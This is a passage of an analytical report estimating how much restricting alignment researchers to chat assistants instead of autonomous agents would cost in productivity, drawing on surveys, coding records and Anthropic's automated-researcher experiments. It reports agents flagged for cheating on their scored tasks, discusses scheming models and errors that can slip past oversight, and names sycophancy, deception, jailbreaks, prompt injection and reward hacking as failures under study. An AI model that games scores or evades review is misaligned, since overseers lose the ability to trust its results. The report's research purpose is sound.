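| January to March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April to June 2026 | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

Nobody could do 24 hours' worth of unassisted work in a normal day, so AI probably contributed to the work on most of the days in the last column. The first 2% comes from only two days, so the rise from about 1% in late 2025 to 8% by mid-2026 is the clearer change.

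But three quarters of the days in the last quarter still had less than 12 hours' worth of merged work, or one and a half eight-hour days. AI may still have saved substantial time on those days, because contributors also review code, attend meetings and write code that never gets merged, and Epoch AI did not know how many hours they worked. Its estimates are also rough. For the typical pull request, the highest of the three was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI treats the results as an upper bound on time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

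The rise is also weak evidence about the gap between agents and chat assistants. These contributors were building an agent and could have used it throughout the period, so the jump in 2026 more likely came from better models than from a switch from chat to agents.

### Separating agents from chat

All the estimates so far compare working with AI to working without it. Someone imagining working without AI may forget how much a chat assistant would have helped, and credit the agent with the entire productivity gain.

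METR's survey allows a rough comparison of chat and agents, although it did not ask about chat directly. In response to the same question about each year, respondents estimated their value uplift at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and expected 2.5x for March 2027. On average, they had used AI for programming for 19 months but agents for only seven, so many were probably using chat assistants and autocomplete in March 2025 and agents a year later. Dividing 2 by 1.3 gives a gap of about 1.5x.

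If people overstate AI's help by the same factor in both years, the error cancels out of this ratio. The ratio still includes improvements in the models themselves, which make the gap look larger than it is. Some respondents already had agents in March 2025, which makes the gap look smaller. People may also misremember how useful last year's tools felt.

Anthropic's surveys would give a larger gap. In 2025, Anthropic staff reported a 50% gain in productivity, two to three times the gain from a year earlier. The earlier gain, from before Claude Code came out, would have been about 17% to 25%, or roughly 1.2x. Dividing the 4x of March 2026 by 1.2x gives 3.3x. METR's ratio is the better guide because it comes from the same people answering the same question and includes only one year of model improvement.

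One study directly compared an answering tool with an agent. Perplexity, which offers both, co-authored it. According to PPC Land's *Perplexity co-authored the study that praises its own AI agents*, the study estimated time savings from a model of how people work, not from observation. The model assumed that people using the search tool would do every step except research by hand. Real users could have asked a chat assistant for help with those steps, so the assumption overstates the agent's advantage.

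Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) is more useful because it covers chatbots and agents separately. It surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March. Of these, 81% had used AI in their research, but only 20% used a coding agent every week. If all the weekly agent users are among the 81%, about three quarters of the other respondents had also used AI, so comparing the two groups mostly compares agents with chat assistants.

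Over the previous six months, agent users had posted about 75% more working papers than others in the same discipline and at the same career stage. They had started only about 10% more empirical projects and showed no sign of having submitted more papers to journals. Many had adopted agents too recently for their projects to reach a journal. Agents may also help more with starting a project than with finishing it, much as developers on GitHub increased their commits more than their releases.

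Agent users were more often at top universities, and early adopters may already have been more productive, so these differences don't show that agents caused the extra papers. Anthropic is now running a randomized experiment that gives social scientists access to Claude Code. Since most of them have already tried chatbots, the experiment could come close to measuring what an agent adds for researchers who already have a chat assistant.

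## Agents carrying out alignment research

Few of the people in these surveys and output records do alignment research. In two experiments in 2026, Anthropic had agents do it. The agents, which Anthropic calls automated alignment researchers (AARs), proposed training methods, tested them and chose what to try next. They scored much better than people in both experiments. But neither experiment included people who went through the same trial and error with a chat assistant, so the agents' lead does not measure the gap between agents and chat assistants.

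### A weak teacher and a strong student

The April experiment was about weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a capable model with only a weaker model as its teacher. The weaker model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used a student model about eight times the size of its teacher. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people had preferred. The teacher labels a set of examples, with many mistakes, and the student trains on those labels. A good method lets the student learn the task without copying the mistakes. The score is called "performance gap recovered" (PGR):

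$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student taught by the teacher}-\text{teacher}}{\text{student taught with correct labels}-\text{teacher}}$$

Each term is an accuracy on test examples. As a made-up example, suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would be right 80% of the time if trained on correct labels. A student that reaches 64.6% by learning from the teacher has a PGR of 0.23, and one that reaches 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97.

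Two researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a score of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, a total of 800 hours between them, and reached 0.97. The agents' work cost about $18,000 in model use and computing.

The agents and the human researchers did not work under equal conditions. Two people working eight-hour days for a week put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The researchers only tuned existing methods, while the agents received the code for those methods and could also invent new ones. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so their best score partly reflects selecting whatever happened to do well on that test. Wen and colleagues don't say what AI tools the two researchers used.

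The agents' methods did not always work on other tasks. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 at judging answers to maths problems and 0.47 at judging code. The second-best reached 0.75 on maths but made the student worse at judging code.

The agents have so far made very fast progress on a small test problem, but the one method that Anthropic tried in production had no measurable benefit. Wen and colleagues applied one of the better methods, which had scored 0.78, to Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's own training system. The model's score on a held-out test rose by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The method uses the student's own preferences between replies to correct the teacher's labels, and on the production data those preferences were too weak to help. Wen and colleagues suspect that a better way of questioning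 the model would have brought out stronger preferences.

Developing the system also produced some evidence about fixed workflows, which a restriction to non-agentic AI might still allow. Wen and colleagues first had the agents follow set steps, from proposing an idea through planning and coding to full training. The agents did better without set steps, because they could test the assumption behind an idea with a small experiment before committing to the idea. Wen and colleagues saw this pattern in many development runs but did not confirm it at full scale. It fits Branwen's argument that agents gain from choosing their own experiments. Agentless did well at fixing bugs with a fixed workflow, but research may suit such workflows less.

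### Ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents a wider set of problems, each a known alignment failure such as sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), deception (stating under pressure something the model knows to be false) or giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours, using a small open model. Each agent read a literature survey and the other agents' results, wrote up a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, received a score and started again.

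Each failure had three to five public benchmarks. A method's score on each benchmark is the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that it closes. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, which is lower when results are uneven. For example, a method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 40%, while an ordinary average would give 57%. A method scores zero if at least one benchmark doesn't improve, or if it makes the model significantly worse at general knowledge, maths or following instructions.

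The agents' best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. They also worked on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. A monitor flagged 2.4% of all the agents' methods for cheating, and none of those became a reported result. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a revised version by the same three researchers, makes a narrower claim in its title and says the methods "largely" preserved general capability.

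For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each. They could use AI to search for papers and write up their proposals, but the ideas had to be their own. Chen, Wen and Kirchner then carried out each proposal as written. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass the best human method for each failure.

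| Alignment failure | Human ideas | Did a valid human idea score above zero? | Hours until the agents passed the best human idea | Gap closed by the agents' best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 7 | Yes | 14.5 | 67% |
| Deception | 6 | Yes | 9.7 | 82% |
| Sycophancy | 4 | Yes | 7.4 | 26% |
| Social bias | 4 | No | 6.7 | 60% |
| Power seeking | 1 | No | 3.5 | 41% |
| Prompt injection | 3 | Yes | 2.8 | 79% |
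| Reward hacking | 5 | No | 0.0 | 96% |

On the four failures where a valid human idea scored above zero, the average was 8.6 hours.

Running an agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working for 6.4 hours cost $128, and a proposal that took a researcher eight hours cost $1,200. The $4 excludes the cost of the graphics processors and the time of the people who built the system and checked the benchmarks.

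The August study also had more success than the April one with a production model. In about 60 hours, an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The measure was Petri, which tests whether a model misbehaves in staged conversations. The agent's best data closed 65% of the gap to a perfect result, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. But the agent optimised for this measure, which covered only the ten failures, so its data might not replace the rest of Anthropic's training.

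### First attempts and repeated attempts

The researchers in the August study could not revise an idea after seeing its results. The power-seeking proposal, for example, closed 23% of the gap but counted as zero because it damaged the model's general abilities. Someone who saw that result might have tried again with gentler training. The agents could revise their ideas after seeing results, and they did so constantly.

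The progress curves are the best evidence of how much the agents' extra attempts mattered, because an agent's first methods are the closest equivalent to a researcher's single attempt. Except on reward hacking, the agents' first methods did not beat the best human idea. On social bias, all four human ideas scored zero, but the agents also had no valid method above zero for the first 6.7 hours. A team that tries 150 methods in 48 hours gets through about 20 in the first 6.4 hours, so the agents typically needed a couple of dozen attempts to overtake a person who had made only one.

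The winning deception methods also suggest that refinement mattered more than the original idea. The best human proposal and the best agent method both train the model on its own honest answers, so that pressure no longer changes what it says. The agent's version adds pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a planted statement is true, which teaches the model to correct false statements without contradicting true ones. The researcher described the settings in the human proposal as starting values, but under the rules nobody could tune them.

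Repeated attempts also inflate the final score, because the highest of many scores is usually due partly to luck. Suppose agents try 150 methods and humans try four, and every method closes 60% of the gap on average, but chance moves each measured score by about 5 points (one standard deviation). The agents' highest score would then be about 73% and the humans' about 65%, an eight-point lead even though all the methods were equally good. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge this bias. It can't explain the result on jailbreaks, where the best human idea closed only 10% of the gap, but it could account for much of a narrow lead.

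The size of the agents' advantage also depends on which results are averaged. In its summary of the study, Anthropic reports that agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and people closed 20%. The 85% is an average of the best method from each of several runs, while the 20% is an average of all six human ideas. When Anthropic compares the best agent method with the best human idea, the agents' method is only 20% better.

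The later attempts also did not clearly make the models much safer. Chen, Wen and Kirchner used Petri, which scores misbehaviour from 1 to 10, to test a few methods from across the rankings for two failures. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a mid-ranked method 5.4 and the top-ranked method 5.7. On prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in material it is reading, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Most of the benefit therefore came from finding a mid-ranked method. If this holds more widely, a tool that allows 20 attempts might do almost as well as one that allows 150, but eight methods on two failures are too few to be sure.

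### Starting from a human idea

Human ideas may have done worse because they weren't tried repeatedly, so Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave them to agents in 30 runs. The agents first carried out a researcher's idea faithfully, then improved it, and could drop it if something else clearly worked better. In another 30 runs, the agents chose their own direction. Both sets did about equally well, so starting from a human idea made little difference.

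This suggests that on a problem with a reliable score, the starting idea matters less than the testing and revision that follow. It does not mean that human ideas are worthless, because agents in both sets read the same human-written literature.

Giving the five agents in a team five different human ideas didn't help. On jailbreaks, those teams explored more kinds of method at first, but the difference disappeared within about 20 attempts. In the April experiment, by contrast, giving each agent a different starting point did help. Agents with one recovered about four times as much of the gap as the researchers had, compared with almost three times as much for agents without one. The starting points were deliberately vague, such as a suggestion to use interpretability tools. When Wen and colleagues instead gave agents specific ideas that Claude had written in advance, the agents did much worse.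 Agents may benefit from different vague starting points but not from a detailed plan.

### The missing group with a chat assistant

The August study compares many attempts by agents with single attempts by people. To separate the effect of using agents from the effect of repeated attempts, the study would also need a group of researchers with a chat assistant and the same computing power as the agents.

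These researchers would work on the same failures and small models, with the same literature survey, five graphics processors and 30-minute limit on training. They could ask Claude Opus 4.8 as many questions as they liked and revise their method after seeing the score for each attempt, but they would have to run everything themselves. A second new group would supervise agents running Claude Opus 4.8, so that both groups included a person. The experimenters would assign people to the groups at random.

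Plotting the scores against the number of attempts would then help show where any advantage came from. If agents and chat assistants led to similar scores after the same number of attempts, the agents' advantage would lie in making more attempts. If the agents were still ahead, they would also be choosing or carrying out their attempts better. A second graph, plotting the scores against hands-on time, would show how much of a researcher's time the agents saved. To remove the bias from taking a maximum, each group could choose its final method from the same number of attempts, and the experimenters could compare the chosen methods on a benchmark neither group had seen.

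Researchers with a chat assistant might keep up with the agents in a short experiment but fall far behind in a long one, mainly because they have to sleep. As an invented example, if a researcher needs 15 minutes per attempt to copy the code, start the run and read the results, they could make 20 attempts in five hours, slightly faster than the agents' pace. But 150 attempts would take the researcher nearly five working days, while the agents, working through the night, would need at most two days.

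Researchers' pay for such a study would come to about $200,000 if 28 people each worked six eight-hour days at $150 an hour. The 30 proposals in the August study cost at most $36,000.

### Research without a score to climb

Both Anthropic studies gave the agents a numerical score to raise, as many research-engineering benchmarks do. Anthropic chose the problem in the April study because it was unusually well suited to automation, and warns that most alignment problems are not as neat.

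In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the open-ended research questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 of model use for each, plus computing for experiments. The people who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

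The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers gave their papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half their model budget. When automated reviews criticised the design of the research, the agents added caveats to their findings but kept the design. GPT-5.6 Sol, working in Codex on one of the questions, failed in much the same ways. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The sample was also small, with only two questions.

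In research like this, an agent could still do the engineering while a person made the decisions. Agents could therefore still save researchers much more hands-on time than question-answering AI, although the agents' papers were of little use by themselves.

Choosing the score also still seems to require people. In one test in the August study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had three teams of agents each optimise a single jailbreak benchmark. The winning methods did well on their own benchmark but, on average, barely changed results on unseen ones. The agents' success in the main study thus depended on people choosing several good benchmarks. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck in alignment research to move from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations.

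*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could write difficult but fair benchmarks for research agents over ten rounds. When the agent worked without guidance, Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100 on its benchmark, which was too easy to be useful. When a person gave the agent a one-sentence brief, Claude Opus 5 scored 83 and 91 on two other benchmarks. When the agent was given detailed instructions and selected source material, the scores were 66 and 84.

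Detailed human direction therefore helped agents design a test, although it had not helped them raise a fixed score. This evidence is also thin, because the unguided result comes from one run in which the agent chose its own subject, and because a harder benchmark is not always better. Automated checks did screen out broken or unfair tasks.

### When nobody notices the mistakes

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) are more concerned about bad alignment research that looks convincing than about obviously bad work, which does little harm because reviewers can reject it. They distinguish "crisp" tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from "fuzzy" tasks, which don't. The most worrying fuzzy tasks are those where people make systematic errors of judgement, which even careful review misses.

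Judging whether a new model is safe to release is one of these tasks. Researchers can't release a possibly dangerous model to find out, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty, and decide how much it proves. They also have to combine results that may share the same flaw. Suppose, for illustration, that a model is equally likely to be scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own) or not, and that each of ten papers reports a result that is three times as likely if the model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls below 0.002%. But if there is still a 10% chance that all ten depend on the same false assumption and so provide no evidence, the chance of scheming is about 5%. An agent that produced all ten papers in a week could easily have built the same false assumption into each.

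Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why agents' mistakes may be harder to catch than human ones. Training a model on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice but leaves the ones they miss. Agents also make mistakes that reviewers would not think to look for, such as naming the file for a scheming test in a way that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, and the amount of work they produce pressures reviewers to hurry.

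Most of these reasons also apply to a chat assistant, which may run on the same model. The main differences are that agents produce more work and a person sees less of it along the way. A researcher who copies each file by hand may notice the revealing file name, and produces less work for others to check. The amount of finished research would therefore probably overstate the agents' advantage more in fuzzy work than in work with a reliable score.

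Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment in which non-experts would use agents to work on research problems that experts had already solved, but too recently for the model to know the answers. The experimenters would vary how people and agents divided the work and how they reviewed it, then count how often each arrangement reached the correct result. Adding teams with only a chat assistant would test the productivity gap on research that has no numerical score to optimize, and would show which kind of team was more often confident in a wrong answer.

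## Estimating what a non-agentic restriction would cost

No study has directly measured how much a non-agentic restriction would reduce research productivity, so any figure has to be calculated. A useful starting point is a model published in July 2026 by Thomas Kwa of METR, which estimates how much more research Anthropic's staff produce now that each merges about eight times as much code as in 2021–2024. The assumptions and conclusions are Kwa's own, and some others at METR disagree with them.

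### From more code to more research

Kwa divides a researcher's output into code and everything else, such as thinking, writing, running experiments and talking to colleagues. If $c$ is the amount of code and $o$ the amount of other work, research output is

$$Y=c^{\beta}\,o^{1-\beta}$$

where β is the coding share, the fraction of a researcher's time that went to coding before AI tools. Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas function and often use it for output that needs more than one input. If code rises by a factor $M$ and the other work stays the same, the uplift in research output is

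$$U=M^{\beta}$$

With β at 0.5, each doubling of code raises research output by 41%. Eight times as much code is three doublings, which multiplies output by about 2.83. Kwa uses 0.5 because it is roughly the median of what people find reasonable when asked, but is very uncertain about it.

The Cobb-Douglas function assumes an elasticity of substitution, σ, of exactly 1. Kwa also works through a general version in which σ can take other values and researchers divide their time to get the most research done. If AI makes coding $g$ times as fast, then

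$$U=\left[\beta g^{\sigma-1}+(1-\beta)\right]^{\frac{1}{\sigma-1}}\qquad M=\frac{g^{\sigma}}{U^{\sigma-1}}$$

Anthropic has published $M$ but not $g$. But for any value of σ, the two equations give the coding speed and uplift that fit an eightfold rise in code.

| Elasticity σ | Coding speedup needed | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift in research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
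| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

The uplift barely changes from row to row of the table. If σ is low, extra code is worth little without extra thinking, so researchers would spend less time coding as it got faster. They would produce eight times as much code only if coding had become enormously faster, and they would gain mainly by using the freed time for other work. If σ is high, code can replace other work, so researchers would spend nearly all their time coding, and a speedup of four or five times would be enough to produce eight times as much code. At $M=8$ the two gains happen to be about the same size.

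Kwa shows that this is partly a coincidence. If $L$ is the natural logarithm of $M$ and σ is near 1, then

$$\ln\frac{U}{M^{\beta}}\approx\tfrac{1}{2}\,\beta(1-\beta)(\sigma-1)\,L\,(L-2)$$

The right-hand side is zero when $L = 2$, or $M = e^2 \approx 7.4$. If code had risen twofold or fiftyfold, σ would matter more.

### Doubts about the eightfold figure

AI probably speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code. Researchers check the code that scores an experiment more carefully than a plotting script, because a bug in the scoring code can ruin the result. Kwa tried a version in which the speedups differ, for example 9.4x for low-stakes code and 2.1x for high-stakes code. On assumptions Kwa finds plausible, the uplift falls to between 2.3x and 2.7x.

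A more serious problem is that AI may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers completed tasks with and without AI, and their finished changes had between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many added lines when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold rise by a middle value of 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much code. This gives an uplift between 1.84x and 2.08x in the version with two kinds of code.

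Kwa doubts that longer code could account for much more than this. Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that period, and the newer models did not seem much wordier than the ones they replaced. But Kwa notes that very fast coding could make code longer, because nobody would have time to read it.

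Some of the extra code may also come from low-value "Cadillac tasks". Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing a project's entire statistical method for a single check. Such work still has some value if people use their time sensibly. Someone who spends an hour with AI building a tool that would have taken 25 hours by hand must think it worth at least an hour of their other work. Each of those 25 hours therefore counts for at least 1/25 of a normal hour.

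But people may not use their time sensibly. They may write more code because it has become fun, and the developers in METR's study believed AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. Anthropic also sells software, so some of the extra code went into products rather than research.

Nate Rush, a co-author of METR's developer trials, gives these objections more weight. Rush finds a twofold uplift plausible but thinks Kwa changed his mind too much because of one number. Rush estimates that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5 times, which would be an uplift of about 1.6x by Kwa's formula. Kwa still thinks the uplift from coding agents is probably above 2x, with 2.5x as a reasonable central estimate.

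### Turning the model into a cost factor

Kwa did not apply the model to a ban on agents; the adaptation below is new. Its results illustrate what different assumptions imply and are not measurements.

Let $m$ be the amount of code researchers produce with agents divided by the amount they would produce with question-answering AI. If agents and question-answering AI help equally with everything other than code, that help cancels out, and

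$$\text{cost factor}=m^{\beta}$$

A cost factor of 2x means researchers under the restriction would get half as much done in the same time. The factor covers only human work and, for now, leaves out computing power.

| Source of $m$ | $m$ | β | Cost factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code per person at Anthropic | 8 | 0.5 | 2.83x |
| The same, corrected for longer code | 4.4 | 0.5 | 2.1x |
| GitHub commits, agents against autocomplete | 2 | 0.5 | 1.4x |
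| Lines at Anthropic, applied to theory | 8 | 0.1 | 1.2x |
| Lines at Anthropic, applied to experiments | 8 | 0.8 | 5.3x |

None of these values of $m$ comes from a comparison with a modern chat assistant. The eightfold figure is almost certainly too high, because it also includes model improvements since 2024. The invented 3.2x gap from the earlier example of engineers going back to chat would give a cost factor of 1.8x.

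The corrected figure of 4.4 has the same flaw, and the correction is based on ten people using early 2025 models. A direct comparison of agents with chat assistants would not need this correction if both used the same model and produced code of the same length.

The GitHub figure is a ratio of commits, and longer code inflates commit counts less than line counts. But Demirer and colleagues use 2022 autocomplete as their baseline, so the gap between agents and a current chat assistant is presumably smaller. For the most active quarter of developers, $m$ is about 1.6 and the cost factor is about 1.3x.

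Studies of people who already had AI tools suggest even lower values. In the organisations that already used Cursor, merged pull requests rose by 39% after its agent became the default, which gives a cost factor of about 1.2x. Agarwal and colleagues found a 3% rise in commits in projects with an AI editor, which would imply almost no cost, though some of those projects may already have been using agents.

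At these smaller values of $m$, σ matters more. If $m$ is 2 and the coding share β is 0.5, the general formula gives a cost factor of 1.3x when σ is 2 and 1.5x when σ is 0.5. This range is still narrower than the uncertainty about $m$.

The last two rows show how much the kind of research matters. A theorist who spends a tenth of the week coding would lose about a fifth of their output, and an experimenter who spends four fifths of it coding would lose about four fifths. Both values of β are assumptions, and the formula probably exaggerates the difference between the two. Agents can help theorists with long searches for proofs, which the formula counts only as code. Experimenters are unlikely to get eight times as much useful code if they have to think about each result before writing the next script.

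The assumption that agents and chat assistants help equally with other work is also doubtful. Kwa counts running experiments as other work, and an agent can start runs and read logs while a chat assistant cannot. If people can do 1.3 times as much other work with agents as with chat assistants, the cost factor in the first row rises from 2.83x to 3.2x.

### A trial with social scientists

A randomized trial outside AI research found a much smaller effect. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports on 400 social scientists who did not yet use coding agents and received Claude Code free for two months. Over six months, they started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but did not submit or post more papers. This would imply a productivity gap of about 1.14x if research output is measured by projects started, but no sign of a gap if it is measured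 by papers.

This comparison is closer to one between agents and chat assistants than the coding records are, because the control group still had chat assistants. But it measures the effect of being offered Claude Code, and many people seem to have made little use of it. For example, 42% of those offered it used AI for analysis, against 35% of the control group. Anthropic found that regular use of coding agents among the social scientists it surveyed doubled to 40% between March and October, so some of the control group had probably started using agents too. Taking agents away from alignment researchers who use them every day should therefore reduce their productivity by more than 14%. The lack of extra papers is harder to dismiss, although six months is a short time to finish a paper.

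### Allowing for computing power

Faster researchers still have to share the same computers, which limits how much agents can speed up research. Redwood Research's rough formula makes progress proportional to $\text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{computing power}^{0.45}$. With computing power fixed, a 2.83-fold drop in labour productivity would slow progress by a factor of $2.83^{0.55}$, or 1.77. A research agenda that takes 12 months with agents would then take about 21 months without them.

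| Labour cost factor | Cost factor with computing power fixed | Time for a 12-month agenda |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4x | 1.2x | 15 months |
| 2.1x | 1.5x | 18 months |
| 2.83x | 1.77x | 21 months |
| 5.3x | 2.5x | 30 months |

Redwood Research is unsure of the exponents and considers 0.7 and 0.3 plausible for labour too. The 12-month agenda would take 25 months with an exponent of 0.7 and 16 months with 0.3, instead of 21. Theory needs hardly any computing power, so its slowdown factor of 1.2x should stay about the same. Experiments on small models probably fall between theory and the large training runs that the formula describes.

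A laboratory could also make up for the loss by giving the restricted researchers more computing power. By the same formula, about 3.6 times as much would cancel a 1.77-fold loss. Kwa estimates that computing power grows threefold a year, so this is a little over a year's growth, provided alignment teams receive their share. Hiring would be less effective. Redwood Research considers extra people much less useful than the same people working faster, so nearly three times as many researchers would not fully replace a 2.83-fold speedup.

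Computing power may not stay fixed. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers get faster has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments. If computing power rises in proportion to labour, the exponents add up to 1 and the full 2.83x applies. A restriction would then slow the researchers and remove the reason to buy them more computing power, but the laboratory could spend the savings on something else.

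A newer estimate of Anthropic's overall pace provides a rough check on the 1.77x. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on 11 weeks of work by a small team, which examined the company's internal data and interviewed staff. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the assessment as finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra pace, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its previous level, which is close to the 1.77x.

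The close match with 1.77x is probably luck. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks put the acceleration as low as 1.1x or as high as 2.9x, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4x. Tadepalli argues that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once the added computing power is counted, which would make AI's contribution less than 1.5x. Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Most importantly, the assessment compares Anthropic's present pace with its pace in the recent past, when its staff already had agents, so it doesn't compare agents with chat.

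### Two estimates of how well code replaces other work

Demirer and colleagues estimated σ at 0.25 from GitHub data. Kwa argues that it must be at least about 0.5, because a lower value would require Anthropic's staff to code more than 23 times as fast as before while spending less than 17% of their time coding, and neither seems believable. Transcripts from METR's staff fit this view, since the largest time saving was about 13x, even on tasks done with an agent.

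At σ = 0.25, an eightfold rise in code would require coding to be about 270 times as fast and to take up only 1.5% of people's time. But this argument against a low σ depends on the eightfold figure. If code actually rose 4.4-fold, coding would need to be about 31 times as fast and take up 7% of people's time, which is much more plausible. If code only doubled, a low σ poses no problem.

The two numbers also measure different things. The GitHub estimate measures how well one stage's output, such as lines of code, can replace human effort at the next stage. Kwa's σ measures how well code can replace all the other work in research. Extra code is a poor replacement for checking that code, but it might replace some thinking, for example when a researcher runs ten variants of an experiment instead of working out which is best.

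The GitHub model holds human effort at the later stages fixed, while Kwa's model lets researchers move their time to wherever it is most useful. This difference can matter more than σ. With σ at 0.25 and β at 0.5, eight times as much code raises research output by only 26% if people don't reallocate their time. If they move nearly all their coding time into other work, the uplift is about 2.5x.

Real researchers are probably somewhere between these cases. Someone who saves three hours of coding can spend them designing the next experiment, but not if they have to wait for a shared cluster, or if a colleague has to approve the design. It would help to know what an alignment team's members do with the hours agents save them before applying Kwa's formula to the team.

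Predictions based on the low σ can also understate the benefits of agents. Demirer and colleagues used it to predict the effects of interactive agents as if the agents only wrote code, and their predictions for files, commits and pull requests were about two thirds too low.

### Research that takes few human hours

Kwa's formula assumes that a person takes part in all the work. It covers a researcher who uses agents as tools, but not agents that propose and test methods for two days while the researcher does something else. A restriction would slow the first kind of work and stop the second altogether.

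In a hypothetical laboratory, ten researchers together produce 10 units of research a week with chat assistants and 28 with agents, so restricting them to chat assistants would reduce output by a factor of 2.8. If the laboratory also runs 1,000 more agents unattended, and each adds a tenth of a unit a week, total output rises to 128 units and the factor rises to 12.8. The factor would keep rising as the laboratory bought more computers, regardless of what share of their time the researchers had once spent on coding.

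People still have to check the results. If each unit from the unattended agents takes four hours to check, 100 units take 400 hours, the full working week of all ten researchers. The laboratory then produces 100 units, ten times its output with chat. If each unit takes 40 hours to check, the researchers can check only 10 a week, and they would do better to use agents on their own projects. The additional output lost to a restriction therefore depends on how quickly people can check an agent's work. The loss could be huge for problems where results can be scored reliably and close to nothing for conceptual research.

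The model in Anthropic's August study cost about $4 an hour, so price would not do much to limit the use of agents. It is less clear how much research agents already do on their own. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies track the share of their AI research that AI performs. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic put the share Claude leads at 26%. Adding that share to the factors above would count some work twice, because the eightfold rise in code already includes code from agents that work largely unattended.

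### The cost at each level of restriction

The calculations so far compare full delegation (Level 4) with text answers only (Level 1). There is less evidence on Levels 2 and 3, so the shares in this table are conjecture. The last column assumes, for illustration, a cost factor of 2x for Level 1.

| Level | Share of the agents' gain kept (conjecture) | Cost factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Text answers only | None, by definition | 2x |
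| 2. Code execution within a single answer | About half | 1.3x |
| 3. A person approves each step | About three quarters, while the person is at the screen | 1.1x |
| 4. Full delegation | All | 1x |

The guess for Level 3 comes from Demirer and colleagues' separate figures for interactive and autonomous agents. Interactive agents account for about 76% of the additional commits from both kinds combined. Their share is 90% among the most active developers, but only 48% when counting pull requests instead of commits. These figures may be too high for Level 3, because interactive agents include Claude Code, which can take many steps without asking. Demirer and colleagues describe the boundary between the two kinds as increasingly blurred.

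Approving each step also takes up more of a researcher's attention than the time spent clicking. The median physics task in *FrontierPhysics* took 111 tool calls. Approving them at ten seconds each would take about 18 minutes, compared with 3.7 hours for carrying them out by hand. But if the task lasts 1.7 hours, a request arrives about once a minute, and the researcher can do little else in between. Reading every command properly before approving it, at 30 seconds each, would take nearly an hour. The researcher could hardly run four agents at once, which gave a large advantage in the example of repeated repairs.

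The guess for Level 2 is less certain because the benchmarks disagree. Checking accounted for nearly all of the gain on long Lean proofs and almost none on short bug fixes. A model that can test its code before replying should hand over fewer broken scripts. If seven out of ten rounds of copying and pasting come from errors that a short test would catch, the researcher would need only three. Level 2 might keep most of the gain for small interpretability experiments that fit inside the model's workspace. It might keep only a quarter for training runs on a large cluster, because a person would still have to start every run and bring back the results.

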